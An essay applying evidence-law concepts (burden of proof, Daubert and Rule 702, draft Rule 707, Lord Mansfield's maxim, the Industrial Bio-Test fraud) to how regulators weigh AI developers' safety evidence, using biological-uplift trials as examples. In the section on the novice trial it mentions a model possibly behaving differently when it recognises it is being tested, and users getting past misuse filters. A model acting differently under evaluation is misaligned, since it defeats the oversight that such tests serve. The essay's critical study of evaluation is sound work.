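# Evidence law and the weighing of AI developers' safety evidence

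## What AI developers submit and the questions evidence law asks

Evidence law is the set of rules that courts and government agencies use to decide what information they may consider and how far they may rely on it. Most of it developed for disputes between two parties, such as a buyer and a seller or a prosecutor and a defendant. Regulators of artificial intelligence now face a related task when they judge whether a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, is safe enough to release or keep in use. Most of what they know about the model comes from developer-supplied evidence, meaning test results, reports and arguments from the company that built it. No court or legislature appears to have applied the rules of evidence as a set to this material. The applications to AI that follow are therefore arguments by analogy from legal authorities on truck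 drivers, land deeds and chemical cartels.

### The regulator's problem

The developer chooses the tests, holds the model and the records, and gains from a favourable decision. A regulator who reads that a model failed to help with a dangerous task cannot tell from that alone how many other tests the developer ran, how hard the testers tried, or why they stopped when they did.

Commercial interest enters even earlier, when the tests are designed. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, point out that the companies that create and sell AI also play a key role in designing and promoting evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The same evaluation may be used for marketing, for governance and as evidence for or against regulation. Part of their complaint is that companies and officials discuss evaluations as if they were technical standards.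 Experts in a field agree on such standards, and a recognised professional body usually approves them, but a company's own test may have had neither agreement nor approval. They recall the headlines when GPT-4, an OpenAI model, received a passing score on the bar exam. Practising law differs from passing the exam, and a score on a biology quiz may likewise reveal little about whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work.

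Regulators still need the companies, though. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's frontier AI law, SB 53, describes an arrangement in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, because they hold much of the expertise, while government bodies check their claims. The study presents this as a response to the dilemma that early rules may entrench bad policy, while waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed. After finishing their work on the study, one member of its writing group joined the AI developer Anthropic and one of its advisers joined OpenAI, as its list of contributors discloses. A lawyer would recognise this use of disclosure, which tells readers about an interest in the outcome without treating it as a reason to refuse to read the study.

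### What the developer submits

Developers supply five main forms of evidence. The invented examples below all relate to one claim, "this model does not help novices build a weapon".

- Evaluation results are the findings of particular tests. In a trial with 60 people who had no training in biology, for instance, those with the model got no further through a laboratory exercise than those with only a search engine.
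- A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. It might contain a one-paragraph summary of the novice trial and a description of the filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens.
- A risk report is a developer's written judgement of how much risk a model poses, with reasons. The company might conclude that the risk from novices is very low, because the trial found no benefit and the filter would stop most attempts anyway.
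- A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Here the company might argue step by step that a novice would need help with certain tasks, that the model cannot give it, and that the public release is therefore acceptable.
- An incident report is an account of something that went wrong, such as a user who got past the filter and obtained instructions that it should have blocked.

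The more a document consists of argument rather than raw results, the more of the company's own judgement it contains. A system card summarises results that somebody selected, and a risk report interprets that summary. In an incident report, the company is reporting against its own interest. Lawyers have long treated such statements as more credible, though they are less so if the company also decides which events count as incidents.

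The safety case is the form closest to a legal argument. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace it to industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies once showed that a product was safe by following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules did not push developers to think comprehensively about the dangers of their systems. In a safety case, the developer must argue that the system does not pose unacceptable risk, not just list the good practices it followed. A developer that has followed its safety framework (its published rules for testing its models and deciding which safeguards they need) must also explain why following the framework makes the risk acceptable.

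A safety case has four parts. The objectives are the safety requirements, the arguments are claims that together imply the system meets those requirements, the evidence supports the claims, and the scope is the set of conditions under which the case holds. Buhl and colleagues sketch an example for an imaginary model with a trillion parameters. Anyone with a free account can use the model, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. The objective is to keep the probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The developer allows a margin for some additional training and a year of expected improvement in prompting and supporting software, and must prepare a new case once these changes use up the margin.

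In the sketch, the developer argues from inability, claiming that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. It breaks this claim down into narrower claims that the model lacks particular dangerous capabilities. To support them, it submits a report on how it identified the risks, the results of consulting named experts on where to draw the lines, and an evaluation report that includes the method and the test script. It also submits a report by external red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its faults) and a forecast of how later enhancements might change the model's abilities.

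None of those items measures a probability of one in ten million. The figure depends on the reasoning that connects the tests to the objective, so a critic would do best to challenge that reasoning. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a case built on their sketch would be sound or sufficient. They also report that critics in other industries say safety cases give false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although practitioners mostly believe they do. Their method starts by assuming that a system is unsafe unless convincing arguments show otherwise, which in legal terms is a rule about the burden of proof.

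### Six legal concepts

*Admissibility* is whether a decision-maker may consider a piece of evidence at all. If a company claims that "this model does not help novices build a weapon" and submits a trial with novices as evidence, the question is whether the regulator may consider the trial even though the company paid for it.

*Weight* is how far a piece of evidence should move a decision-maker who does consider it. The trial deserves little weight if the novices had one afternoon and a model that refused most of their questions, because they would probably have failed whether or not the model was capable of helping them.

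*Provenance* is the documented origin and handling of evidence. The regulator would want records of which version of the model the novices used, who marked their work, and whether anyone left results out of the system card.

*Adversarial challenge* is testing by someone with the means and motive to find faults in the evidence. For example, a sceptical biologist with full access to the model might spend a month trying to extract the help that the novices did not get.

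The party with the *burden of proof* must establish a fact, and loses on that point if it fails to do so. If the trial is inconclusive, the burden determines whether the developer must hold the model back or the regulator must let it go ahead.

The *standard of proof* is how sure the decision-maker must be before treating a fact as established. The regulator might accept the claim if it is more likely than not to be true, the usual test in civil courts, or might require something closer to certainty because a mistake could kill many people.

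A document can pass on some of these points and fail on others. The novice trial might have perfect records and still be a poor test, or it might be a good test reported only as a single number, with no records. If a regulator calls evidence "inadequate" without naming the concept, the developer won't know whether to repeat the trial, hand over the logs or give an outsider access.

### Why courts exclude evidence and agencies mostly do not

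Common-law courts, those of England and the systems descended from it, are unusually strict about which evidence they admit. The usual explanation starts with the jury. Lay jurors may give too much credit to rumour or to an impressive expert, they normally give no reasons for their verdict, and a judge cannot make them forget what they have heard. A trial is also usually one final hearing, so a party surprised by a piece of evidence may not have time to find an answer to it. Judges therefore screen evidence beforehand. They restrict hearsay, which is a statement made outside the hearing and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. In US federal courts, they also apply Rule 702 to keep out unreliable expert opinion.

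Agency officials work under different conditions. They often know the subject, decide largely on paper, explain their decisions, and can write back to ask for more information. One American rule reflects the link between evidence rules and juries. In hearings under *§ 771.82 Evidence*, a regulation of the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the Federal Rules of Evidence do not bind the judge. Relevant evidence is admissible if a federal court would admit it in a civil case *without* a jury, and the judge may relax even those rules if doing so would harm neither party's rights and would speed up the hearing or better serve justice.

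Section 556(d) of the *Administrative Procedure Act* is the general American provision on evidence in formal federal agency hearings. The agency may receive any oral or documentary evidence, and as a matter of policy excludes only what is irrelevant, immaterial or unduly repetitious. But it may issue an order only if "reliable, probative, and substantial evidence" supports it. Each party may also submit rebuttal evidence and may cross-examine as far as "a full and true disclosure of the facts" requires. Under the next subsection, the transcript, exhibits and filed papers form the exclusive record for the decision. If the agency relies on an important fact from outside the evidence, a party who asks in time may try to disprove it.

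Section 556(d) places the burden of proof on "the proponent of a rule or order", unless another statute provides otherwise. For AI, who bears that burden would depend largely on how a legislature framed the decision. If a company needed a licence before releasing a model, it would presumably be the proponent and have to prove its case. If companies could release models freely and an agency wanted to stop one, the agency would be the proponent, and gaps in the company's evidence would weaken the agency's case. The section also allows an agency to take evidence on initial licence applications in writing when this prejudices no party, which would suit a technical file on a model. It does not bind state regulators, and it binds federal ones only where the law requires this kind of formal hearing.

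The U.S. Supreme Court's *Richardson v. Perales* (1971) is the leading decision on how far an agency may rely on written reports from people who do not testify. Pedro Perales, a truck driver, claimed disability benefits after hurting his back in 1965. His doctor testified in person that he was permanently disabled. Five other physicians who had examined him did not attend, but their written reports were used against his claim. One described him as "obviously holding back". A medical adviser who had never examined him also testified about what the reports showed. The hearing examiner rejected the claim. The court of appeals agreed that the examiner could consider the reports, but held that uncorroborated hearsay could not amount to substantial evidence when the claimant had objected to it and live medical witnesses had contradicted it.

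The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Substantial evidence is "more than a mere scintilla", or enough that a reasonable mind might accept it as adequate to support a conclusion, and the Court held that written reports could meet that test. It gave nine reasons, several of them about who had written the reports and how. The physicians had examined Perales personally, using accepted procedures. The state agency had brought three of them into the case and each had received a fee, but the Court saw no interest in the outcome beyond professional curiosity. They came from different specialties, worked independently and did not contradict one another. Perales could have requested subpoenas to cross-examine them but never did. The Court also noted that live medical testimony at more than 20,000 hearings a year would seriously drain money and doctors' time. Justice Douglas, in dissent,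 thought cross-examination of the doctors was essential and would not have let hearsay alone defeat the claim.

By analogy, a regulator could base a decision on a written evaluation report even if nobody who wrote it ever testifies. But most of the Court's reasons for trusting written reports do not apply when the report comes from a developer. Its writers work for the company whose product is under review. Five favourable evaluations from one company support each other less than the findings of five separate doctors do, because the same team may have picked the model version, the prompts and the passing score for all five. An outside critic usually has no power to subpoena the writers, and so cannot be faulted for failing to question them. The analogy fits much better when the report comes from an external tester who worked with the model directly, took a fee but had no stake in the result,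 and is willing to answer questions.

Nearly half a century later, in *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether an expert's testimony can be substantial evidence when she withholds her data. A former construction worker had lost part of a disability claim because a vocational expert testified that the economy contained 240,000 "bench assembler" jobs and 120,000 "sorter" jobs he could do. She said the numbers came partly from her own surveys, which she declined to hand over because they were in confidential client files. The judge at the hearing would not make her produce them, even with the names removed. Again by six to three, the Court refused to rule that such testimony can never be substantial evidence. Justice Kagan accepted that a factfinder may draw an adverse inference, the conclusion that evidence a party withheld or destroyed would have hurt that party.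 But the factfinder need not draw it if the expert is otherwise trustworthy and has a good reason for keeping the data private. Ordinary federal civil procedure is stricter and requires an expert witness to produce all the data she considered.

Justice Gorsuch dissented, writing that for all anyone could tell the numbers "may have come out of a hat". He also criticised lower courts for concluding that, because strict evidence rules do not apply, anything an expert says is enough. An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake. It can accept every document a developer submits and still find that together they do not prove the developer's claim. Substantial evidence is also a low standard that courts use to review findings an agency has already made, so an official who asks only whether a decision would survive review has not considered whether the model is safe.

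In the European Union, free evaluation is the starting point in the courts as well. In *Some Thoughts on Procedure and Evidence before the EU Courts*, Valančius (2024), a former judge of the EU's General Court, discusses competition and sanctions cases. He explains that only the reliability of a piece of evidence is decisive when the EU courts evaluate it. In competition cases, the European Commission has the burden of proof, and the company is protected mainly by procedure. It may see the Commission's file and reply to it, and in principle the Commission may use only documents that it mentioned in its formal statement of objections. In sanctions cases, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, may freeze someone's funds without warning and give its grounds at the same time or immediately afterwards, because advance notice would remove the element of surprise.

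All of these protections are meant for cases where the authority holds the evidence and the company needs to see it. With a frontier model, the developer holds most of the evidence and the authority needs to see it, so a right of access to the authority's file does not help the authority.

### Lord Mansfield's maxim

An older English principle addresses that imbalance more directly. In *Blatch v Archer* (1774), Lord Mansfield called it a maxim that evidence should be weighed according to the proof one party could have produced and the other could have rebutted. The same evidence can therefore deserve different weight depending on who offers it. If a merchant has a ledger but testifies from memory instead, his recollection deserves less belief than that of a customer who never had a ledger.

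Later courts have used the maxim against parties who stayed silent about things they knew. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kirby v. Tallmadge* (1896), Maria Tallmadge had paid for land in Washington that a family friend held in his own name. He transferred it to her, but the deed went unrecorded for almost five years, and after his death his heirs sold the same land to Kirby, who claimed to be an innocent purchaser. The circumstances of the sale were suspicious, and Kirby and the other defendants could have explained them but offered no testimony. The Court quoted Mansfield and treated their silence as "a proper subject of comment", though it called a different point decisive.

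The Supreme Court of Canada also refers to *Blatch* in *Snell v. Farrell* (1990), a malpractice case that is closer to a technical dispute. Justice Sopinka wrote that in many malpractice cases the defendant is the one who knows the facts. He concluded that "very little affirmative evidence" from the patient will then justify an inference of causation if there is no evidence to the contrary (quoted in a later judgment on the legal-research site Alexi). The patient still bears the ultimate burden of proof.

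Both halves of Mansfield's maxim apply to a developer that holds all the data. The developer could have produced the full logs of the novice trial, the attempts it abandoned and the results from a version of the model without safeguards, so a bare summary should count for less than the same summary from someone who had nothing else to give. Outsiders had neither the logs nor that version of the model and could not have contradicted the summary, so the absence of published criticism supports the company's claim only very weakly. If a researcher with only an ordinary user account finds a sign that the model does help novices, a regulator following the reasoning in *Snell* would take it seriously until the company answered it. No court has yet had to decide whether to extend the maxim this far.

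The maxim helps a regulator discount a claim, but not learn what is in the missing logs. A company may also reasonably refuse to publish test questions that would help someone make a weapon, and under *Biestek* a good reason for privacy can defeat the adverse inference. But the danger of publishing those questions is a poor reason to withhold them from a regulator with secure facilities.

It also matters whether anyone requested the missing information. Justice Gorsuch, who was more willing than the majority to infer the worst, distinguished refusing a request from not volunteering something, because when nobody has asked there may be "too many other plausible and innocent excuses" for the gap. A regulator who wants to treat a developer's silence as evidence against it should therefore first find out which records exist, request them specifically, and keep a note of the reply.

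## Rule 702: when expert evidence is reliable enough to be heard

The expert in *Biestek* testified about job numbers at an agency hearing, where no rule required anyone to check her methods first. In a federal trial, the judge must check them, and Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side calling the expert to show that the opinion is reliable before a jury hears it. The rule does not bind most agencies, and no company has to satisfy it to release an AI model. But it breaks reliability into separate requirements that a regulator could check one at a time, and thirty years of disputes have shown how parties use and misuse it.

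### How judges came to screen experts

Until 1993 many American courts followed *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court refused to hear evidence from an early lie detector. Under *Frye*, a scientific technique had to be generally accepted in its field. The test was simple, but it could keep out sound work that was new and let in poor work that the field accepted.

The Supreme Court abandoned the general acceptance test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two children had serious limb defects, and their families blamed Bendectin, a drug their mothers had taken for morning sickness. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug causes birth defects. The families' eight experts relied on animal and test-tube experiments, on the drug's chemical structure, and on an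 unpublished reanalysis of the published studies. The lower courts excluded the families' expert evidence because the methods were not generally accepted.

Justice Blackmun wrote that Rule 702 had replaced the *Frye* test. A judge must now decide whether an expert's reasoning is valid and whether it fits the question in the case. He suggested five factors:

- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and has done so
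- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential rate of error
- whether standards control how people carry it out
- whether the field generally accepts it.

No single factor decides whether expert evidence is reliable enough to be heard. The judge should assess the expert's method and leave the conclusion to the jury. Cross-examination remains the normal way to challenge what Justice Blackmun called "shaky but admissible evidence".

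When the case returned to the federal appeals court in California in 1995, Judge Kozinski excluded the families' experts again. He put great weight on whether experts had done their research independently of the lawsuit or had formed their opinions in order to testify. None of these experts had studied Bendectin and limb defects before being hired. Such experts could still testify if they either had peer-reviewed work or explained their method precisely and pointed to an objective source showing that other scientists use it.

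Most developer-supplied evidence would attract the same suspicion, since a company tests for dangerous capabilities largely to support its own decision to release a model. The developer could fairly reply that Kozinski made an exception for fields such as fingerprint analysis, whose main use is in court, and that few people would measure a model's help with biological weapons except to inform a safety decision. That reply answers the objection about purpose, but the company would still have to explain its method. A test would deserve more trust if an outside body designed it, or if the company designed it before it had this model to sell.

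In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court addressed the step from data to conclusion. Robert Joiner, an electrician who had smoked, developed lung cancer after working with fluid contaminated by PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals. His experts cited a study in which infant mice developed tumours after injections of massive doses, and four studies of exposed people. The researchers in one of those four had declined to link the cancer deaths to exposure at the plant, and the subjects in another had also swallowed toxic rice oil. The Court upheld the exclusion of the experts' testimony because a judge may find "simply too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered". A developer leaves a similar gap if it concludes that a model cannot help a terrorist because the model scored poorly on a biology quiz, even if it ran the quiz carefully.

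*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to experts who rely on experience. A tyre had burst on a minivan, killing a passenger, and an analyst concluded by looking at and feeling the tyre that it was defective, although it was bald in places and had two badly repaired punctures. The Court upheld the exclusion of his testimony and said that an expert must show in court "the same level of intellectual rigor" as in ordinary professional work. The same standard applies to a red-teamer who reports only that a skilled team tried hard and got nothing dangerous from the model. A regulator might ask whether the company would accept such a brief account from an engineer who said that a commercial feature worked.

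Many judges nevertheless went on treating weak data or a doubtful method as something for the jury to weigh. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives this as a reason for the 2023 amendment of Rule 702. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules. The amended text says that the party offering the expert must show the court that it is more likely than not that:

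1. the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or decide a fact
2. the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
3. the testimony is the product of reliable principles and methods
4. the opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case.

The "more likely than not" standard applies to these four points, not to the expert's conclusion, so a judge may think an expert is probably wrong and still let the jury hear her.

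### Draft Rule 707 and the output of machines

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, not to software. If an expert uses an AI tool to reach an opinion, the judge examines the tool along with the opinion. But the rule does not clearly cover a police officer who merely "pressed the button", as Furman puts it, and presents a facial recognition match with no idea how the system works. The committee therefore drafted a new Rule 707 and published it for comment in August 2025.

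The version the committee revised in May 2026 covers evidence produced by artificial intelligence that a party offers without an expert and that would fall under Rule 702 if a human witness gave it. The party must establish the same four points. Ordinarily it must provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though in "exceptional circumstances" the court may rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party must also give the other side reasonable notice, so that it has a fair chance to respond. The committee had considered two stricter versions. One would always have required an expert to establish reliability, and the other would also have required an expert at trial whom the other side could cross-examine.

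The draft's explanatory note is more useful to an AI regulator than the rule itself. It tells judges to consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case, what records the system keeps or deletes, and whether others can reproduce the output. It also tells them to consider whether bodies independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether those bodies and the opposing party can access it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party offering the evidence has not shown the method to be reliable. But an expert may overcome this by describing how the system was trained and citing validation studies that found a low error rate.

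Developers often use one model to grade another model's answers, and they may report the grades without saying how often the grader is wrong. The same gap troubled the committee. Under a rule like the draft, the developer would have to produce someone who could explain the grader, or show how its grades compare with those of human experts on similar answers.

Of the 59 written comments submitted by the February 2026 deadline, three supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. LexBlog (2026) reports that the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, feared new obstacles for routine material such as location data and surveillance footage. Other critics thought the draft too narrow because it covers only evidence that a party admits came from AI. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal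 Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) objected that the published text would encourage parties to bring unreliable evidence. The draft might do this by setting out a way to use AI output without an expert. The May revision, which usually requires an expert, partly addresses that objection.

The revised draft does not fully answer a related objection. Under it, an expert might satisfy the judge before the trial and never appear before the jury. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* asks whether the other side can meaningfully test such evidence with no one to cross-examine. Both the draft and the objection are relevant to safety reports, because a company can validate a test thoroughly and still leave a regulator with no one to question about a surprising result.

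The Department of Justice told the committee at its May meeting that it would prefer no rule, arguing that judges can already demand an expert and that the problem has yet to appear in court. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, replied that her colleagues already see such evidence. She distinguished software that copies the contents of a phone from an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns and relationships, and argued that only the AI tool does an expert's work and needs to be scrutinized as an expert would be.

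Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School proposes to fill the gap instead by treating statements by AI as hearsay (abstract reproduced in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*). Witnesses could then generally repeat a chatbot's statement only under an exception that courts have developed for hearsay. The committee had doubted that the hearsay rule would apply, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a machine.

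On 7 May 2026 the committee decided to consult AI specialists and litigators on the revised draft before any further round of public comment. It planned to hear from them at its autumn meeting, both on this draft and on a companion rule about deepfakes, Rule 901(c). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that no version could take effect for more than three years. Govly (2026), which collects official notices, lists the meeting for 15 October in Boston. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026), published the next day, reported warnings from OpenAI and Meta as judges considered the changes, but the meeting's outcome is unclear from press accounts. Law360's undated *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

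### A claim about novices under the four requirements

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its model "gives novices no meaningful help with biological weapons", and relies on the 60-person laboratory trial imagined earlier. If the regulator borrowed Rule 702's four requirements, the company's report would need much more than a comparison of two averages.

To help the decision-maker, expert evidence has to bear on the question the regulator must answer. The report would need to state who counts as a novice, which steps towards a weapon the trial represents, and what the comparison group could use. It would also need to state how large an improvement would count as "meaningful", because without that figure no result could contradict the claim.

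The choice of test can change the answer. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) put 322 questions about practical laboratory problems to models and virologists. OpenAI's o3 got 43.8% right, while the experts averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. In a trial described in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model averaged 63%, and those with only the internet averaged 25%. Both results suggest that models can offer substantial help with written tasks.

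*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) instead reports a trial of hands-on work, in which 153 novices were randomly assigned to use either language models or the internet alone. Their laboratory tasks together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5% of the group with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with nearly 7% of the internet-only group. A developer could cite this trial and an opponent could cite the other two, so the report would need an explanation of why its chosen test is the right substitute for the real danger.

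**Sufficient facts or data.** Those percentages in the laboratory trial represent only four or five people in each group. The model group did better on four of the five tasks, and when the researchers pooled the data, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with plausible values from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with a model that hinders novices and with one that more than doubles their chances of success. "No significant difference" accurately describes the main result, but it would not prove that the model gives no meaningful help.

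The imagined trial, with 30 people in each group, is weaker still. If 10% of novices can complete the task unaided, the trial would detect a doubling of the success rate less than one time in five. To detect it four times out of five, the company would need about 200 people in each group. Even if none of the 30 people with the model succeeded, the true success rate with the model could be almost 10%. The report should therefore give the smallest effect that the trial could reliably have detected. If that effect is larger than the one the company calls meaningful, the data are insufficient for the claim.

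**Reliable principles and methods.** To apply the *Daubert* factors, the regulator would want the test plan as it stood before the trial began, the marking scheme, and a measure of how often two markers agreed. It would also want the test's error rate, especially the rate of misses, where the model helps novices but the test fails to show it. One way to estimate the miss rate is to give a third group of novices a human virologist as a tutor. If the trial cannot detect the tutor's help, its failure to detect the model's help is very weak evidence that the model doesn't help.

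Published research gives little reason to take the reliability of AI tests on trust. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) from leading conferences, found that only 16% of the studies used statistical methods to compare models. A benchmark's official answers may also be wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that published literature contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used benchmark. A later review by the exam's makers put the share at about 18%. In a safety test, such mistakes tend to favour the developer, because a model that gives the correct answer loses marks and looks less capable than it is.

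The benchmarks in Bean's review come from academic papers, not from companies' internal weapons tests. Those tests may be better, but outsiders often cannot tell. For *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies to draw up a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations. A company that followed the standard would supply much of what is needed to meet this requirement.

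**Reliable application to the facts.** A good method can still produce a bad conclusion about this model. The report would have to identify the version that the novices used and list every difference from the version on sale. It would also have to say whether the model refused requests during the trial, how much training the novices had in getting round refusals, and whether the model might have behaved differently because it recognised that it was being tested. The regulator would also need a list of every other trial the company ran. A study of models from mid-2025 cannot support a claim about one released at the end of 2026.

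*Joiner* applies most directly here. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that developers should have to state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, for example that the tests cover the relevant threats and that testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. The novice trial's conclusion depends on at least one more assumption, that novices who fail in a few weeks would also fail in a year. Each assumption may be reasonable, but if the report does not state it, the regulator has only the company's word for the step from data to opinion.

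The company could meet all four requirements with a more modest claim, such as "in an eight-week trial, this version did not triple novices' success at these five tasks". That claim would be far less useful for publicity, and a regulator would then have to decide whether it was enough to justify release.

### The case against binding regulators to *Daubert*

In *Regulatory Daubert* (2003), Raul and Dwyer, two practising lawyers, proposed that courts reviewing agency decisions apply *Daubert*'s principles to the agency's science. If a jury deciding one family's claim should not hear unreliable science, it may seem odd to let an agency use it to regulate a whole industry.

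The law professor Thomas McGarity answered the same year in *On the Prospect of "Daubertizing" Judicial Review of Risk Assessment*. He called the likely result a "corpuscular" approach, in which industry lawyers attack each study separately. Every study has flaws. If a judge excludes one because it is small, another because its subjects had other exposures and a third because it used animals, nothing remains, even though the three together might have persuaded a careful scientist. In *Joiner* the Court went through the studies in much this way. Justice Stevens objected in a separate opinion that weighing all the available evidence together is a legitimate scientific method, which the US Environmental Protection Agency uses to assess risks. In 2013 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified PCBs as a cause of cancer in humans, but it relied mainly on evidence about melanoma,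 so the classification does not show that Joiner's experts were right about his lung cancer.

Judging each piece of evidence separately can miss how strong the evidence is as a whole. A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model gives dangerous help, then receives five independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of two. Any one of them would raise the probability only to about 18%, and a judge might dismiss it as weak. All five together would raise it to about 78%. If the warnings share a source, such as one widely copied prompt, the combined probability is much lower, but a regulator can only find that out by looking at them together.

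The objection is stronger for AI than it was for chemicals. Early warnings about a model are likely to be a user's transcript, a small test by a university group, or a memo from a worried employee. None will have a known error rate, and few will have been peer reviewed. A strict threshold would let the company challenge this evidence for defects it helped to cause by controlling the model and the records. That is close to what Lord Mansfield's maxim is meant to prevent. Arguments over admissibility also take time, and the model would normally stay on sale in the meantime.

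American courts have sometimes allowed regulators to weigh studies together rather than one by one. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court upheld limits on lead in petrol although no single study settled the question, observing that "scientific evidence is cumulative". Even under Rule 702, the federal appeals court in Boston held in *Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products* (2011) that a judge had erred by testing each part of an expert's overall judgement alone. These decisions weaken the objection but do not remove it, because a company that wants to delay a decision can still demand a ruling on every piece of evidence.

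A defender of thresholds might reply that the four requirements could apply only to a developer's proof of safety, not to warnings of danger. United States drug law already makes a similar distinction. A manufacturer must use "adequate and well-controlled investigations" to show that a drug works before it can be approved, but "reasonable evidence of a causal association" is enough to require a warning on the label. This difference is justified partly because a needless warning is usually easier to reverse than a harmful product.

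The threshold should apply to each use of a study rather than to the study as a whole. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues contains a reassuring main result and a less reassuring estimate for individual tasks. If the regulator had to label the whole trial as evidence of "safety" or "danger", the company would dispute the label. Evidence law avoids this problem by limiting how a document may be used. For example, a court may admit a letter to show that someone received a warning but not to show that the warning was true. A regulator could likewise refuse to count a small trial as proof of safety and still act on the troubling figures in it.

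Excluding a company's weak tests would also be wasteful. When a trial that can detect only large effects finds none, very large effects become less likely, and a company that expects no credit for imperfect work may do less of it. The regulator would do better to read everything and apply the threshold to the final claim, so that a report that fails the four requirements stays in the file but cannot establish safety by itself.

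Warnings also need some filter, because rivals and cranks can send them. Draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes offers a possible model. Under it, a party's allegation that a video is fake is not enough to trigger an inquiry. The party must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the video is fake, and the other side must then show that it is more likely than not genuine. An AI regulator could ask an outsider for a similar initial showing, and then require the developer to answer with its own records.

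The reply's greatest weakness is its assumption that the developer has to prove safety. If the agency has the burden of proof instead, a developer can offer no proof of safety and spend its money attacking the agency's warnings. A threshold for safety claims would then have almost no effect unless the law also required the developer to file them.

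## Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories: safety studies that could not be traced

A duty to file safety studies helps a regulator only if the studies were done as reported. In the 1970s, American officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), a contract laboratory near Chicago, had not done many of its animal tests as reported. The tests had been used to support the safety of drugs and pesticides already on sale. The reforms that followed deal with the provenance of test data, which the four requirements of Rule 702 largely presuppose.

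### What the inspectors found

Schneider's *Faking It* (1983), a magazine investigation that drew on grand jury testimony, reports that IBT at its height carried out between 35 and 40 percent of all toxicology tests in the United States. In April 1976 Adrian Gross, an investigator at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), read IBT's study of the arthritis drug naproxen and found the results unrealistic. He visited the laboratory and asked for the raw data, in which he repeatedly found the abbreviation "TBD/TDA", meaning that an animal's body was too badly decomposed to examine. Monsanto, which was one of IBT's customers, also traces the discovery to discrepancies between raw data and reports in its own account, *Testing fraud* (2005).

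Conditions in IBT's animal rooms were very poor. In one room, which staff called the Swamp, a faulty watering system flooded the floor, and 80 percent of the animals in a two-year study died. But most of the fabrication that witnesses described happened later, when staff wrote the reports. The chemical company Chemagro had ordered eighteen-month mouse studies of two pesticides, with a control group that would eat a known carcinogen, but IBT ended the studies after fourteen months. Witnesses told the grand jury that Paul Wright, who ran rat toxicology, ordered 1,000 new mice to replace dead ones and told a technician not to record it. Philip Smith, the young technician who wrote the report, said Wright gave him a finished mortality table with almost no early deaths. Too few control mice had survived to be useful, so a manager substituted a group from another company's study. Staff had painted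 the carcinogen on those animals' skin, and Smith was told to convert the dose as if the mice had eaten it.

A Canadian agency became suspicious and asked for the raw mortality data. Smith testified that he then spent more than half his time for four or five months inventing individual deaths to match the table's totals, and IBT sent them to the agency. An AI regulator could be deceived in the same way. If a developer produces logs only when someone asks for them, agreement between the logs and the summary proves little unless the regulator can tell when the logs were made.

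The FDA eventually rejected 618 of the 867 IBT studies it audited, or 71 percent. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had registered 212 pesticides with the help of IBT data, reported in 1983 that only 16 percent of the laboratory's tests were valid. According to its own summary, the EPA first checked whether the raw data supported each report, then reviewed the scientific quality of the studies that passed. From April 1982, the agency presumed that a study needed replacing if the manufacturer had chosen not to audit it. When a study's provenance was missing, the burden of proof therefore moved to the company that wanted to rely on it.

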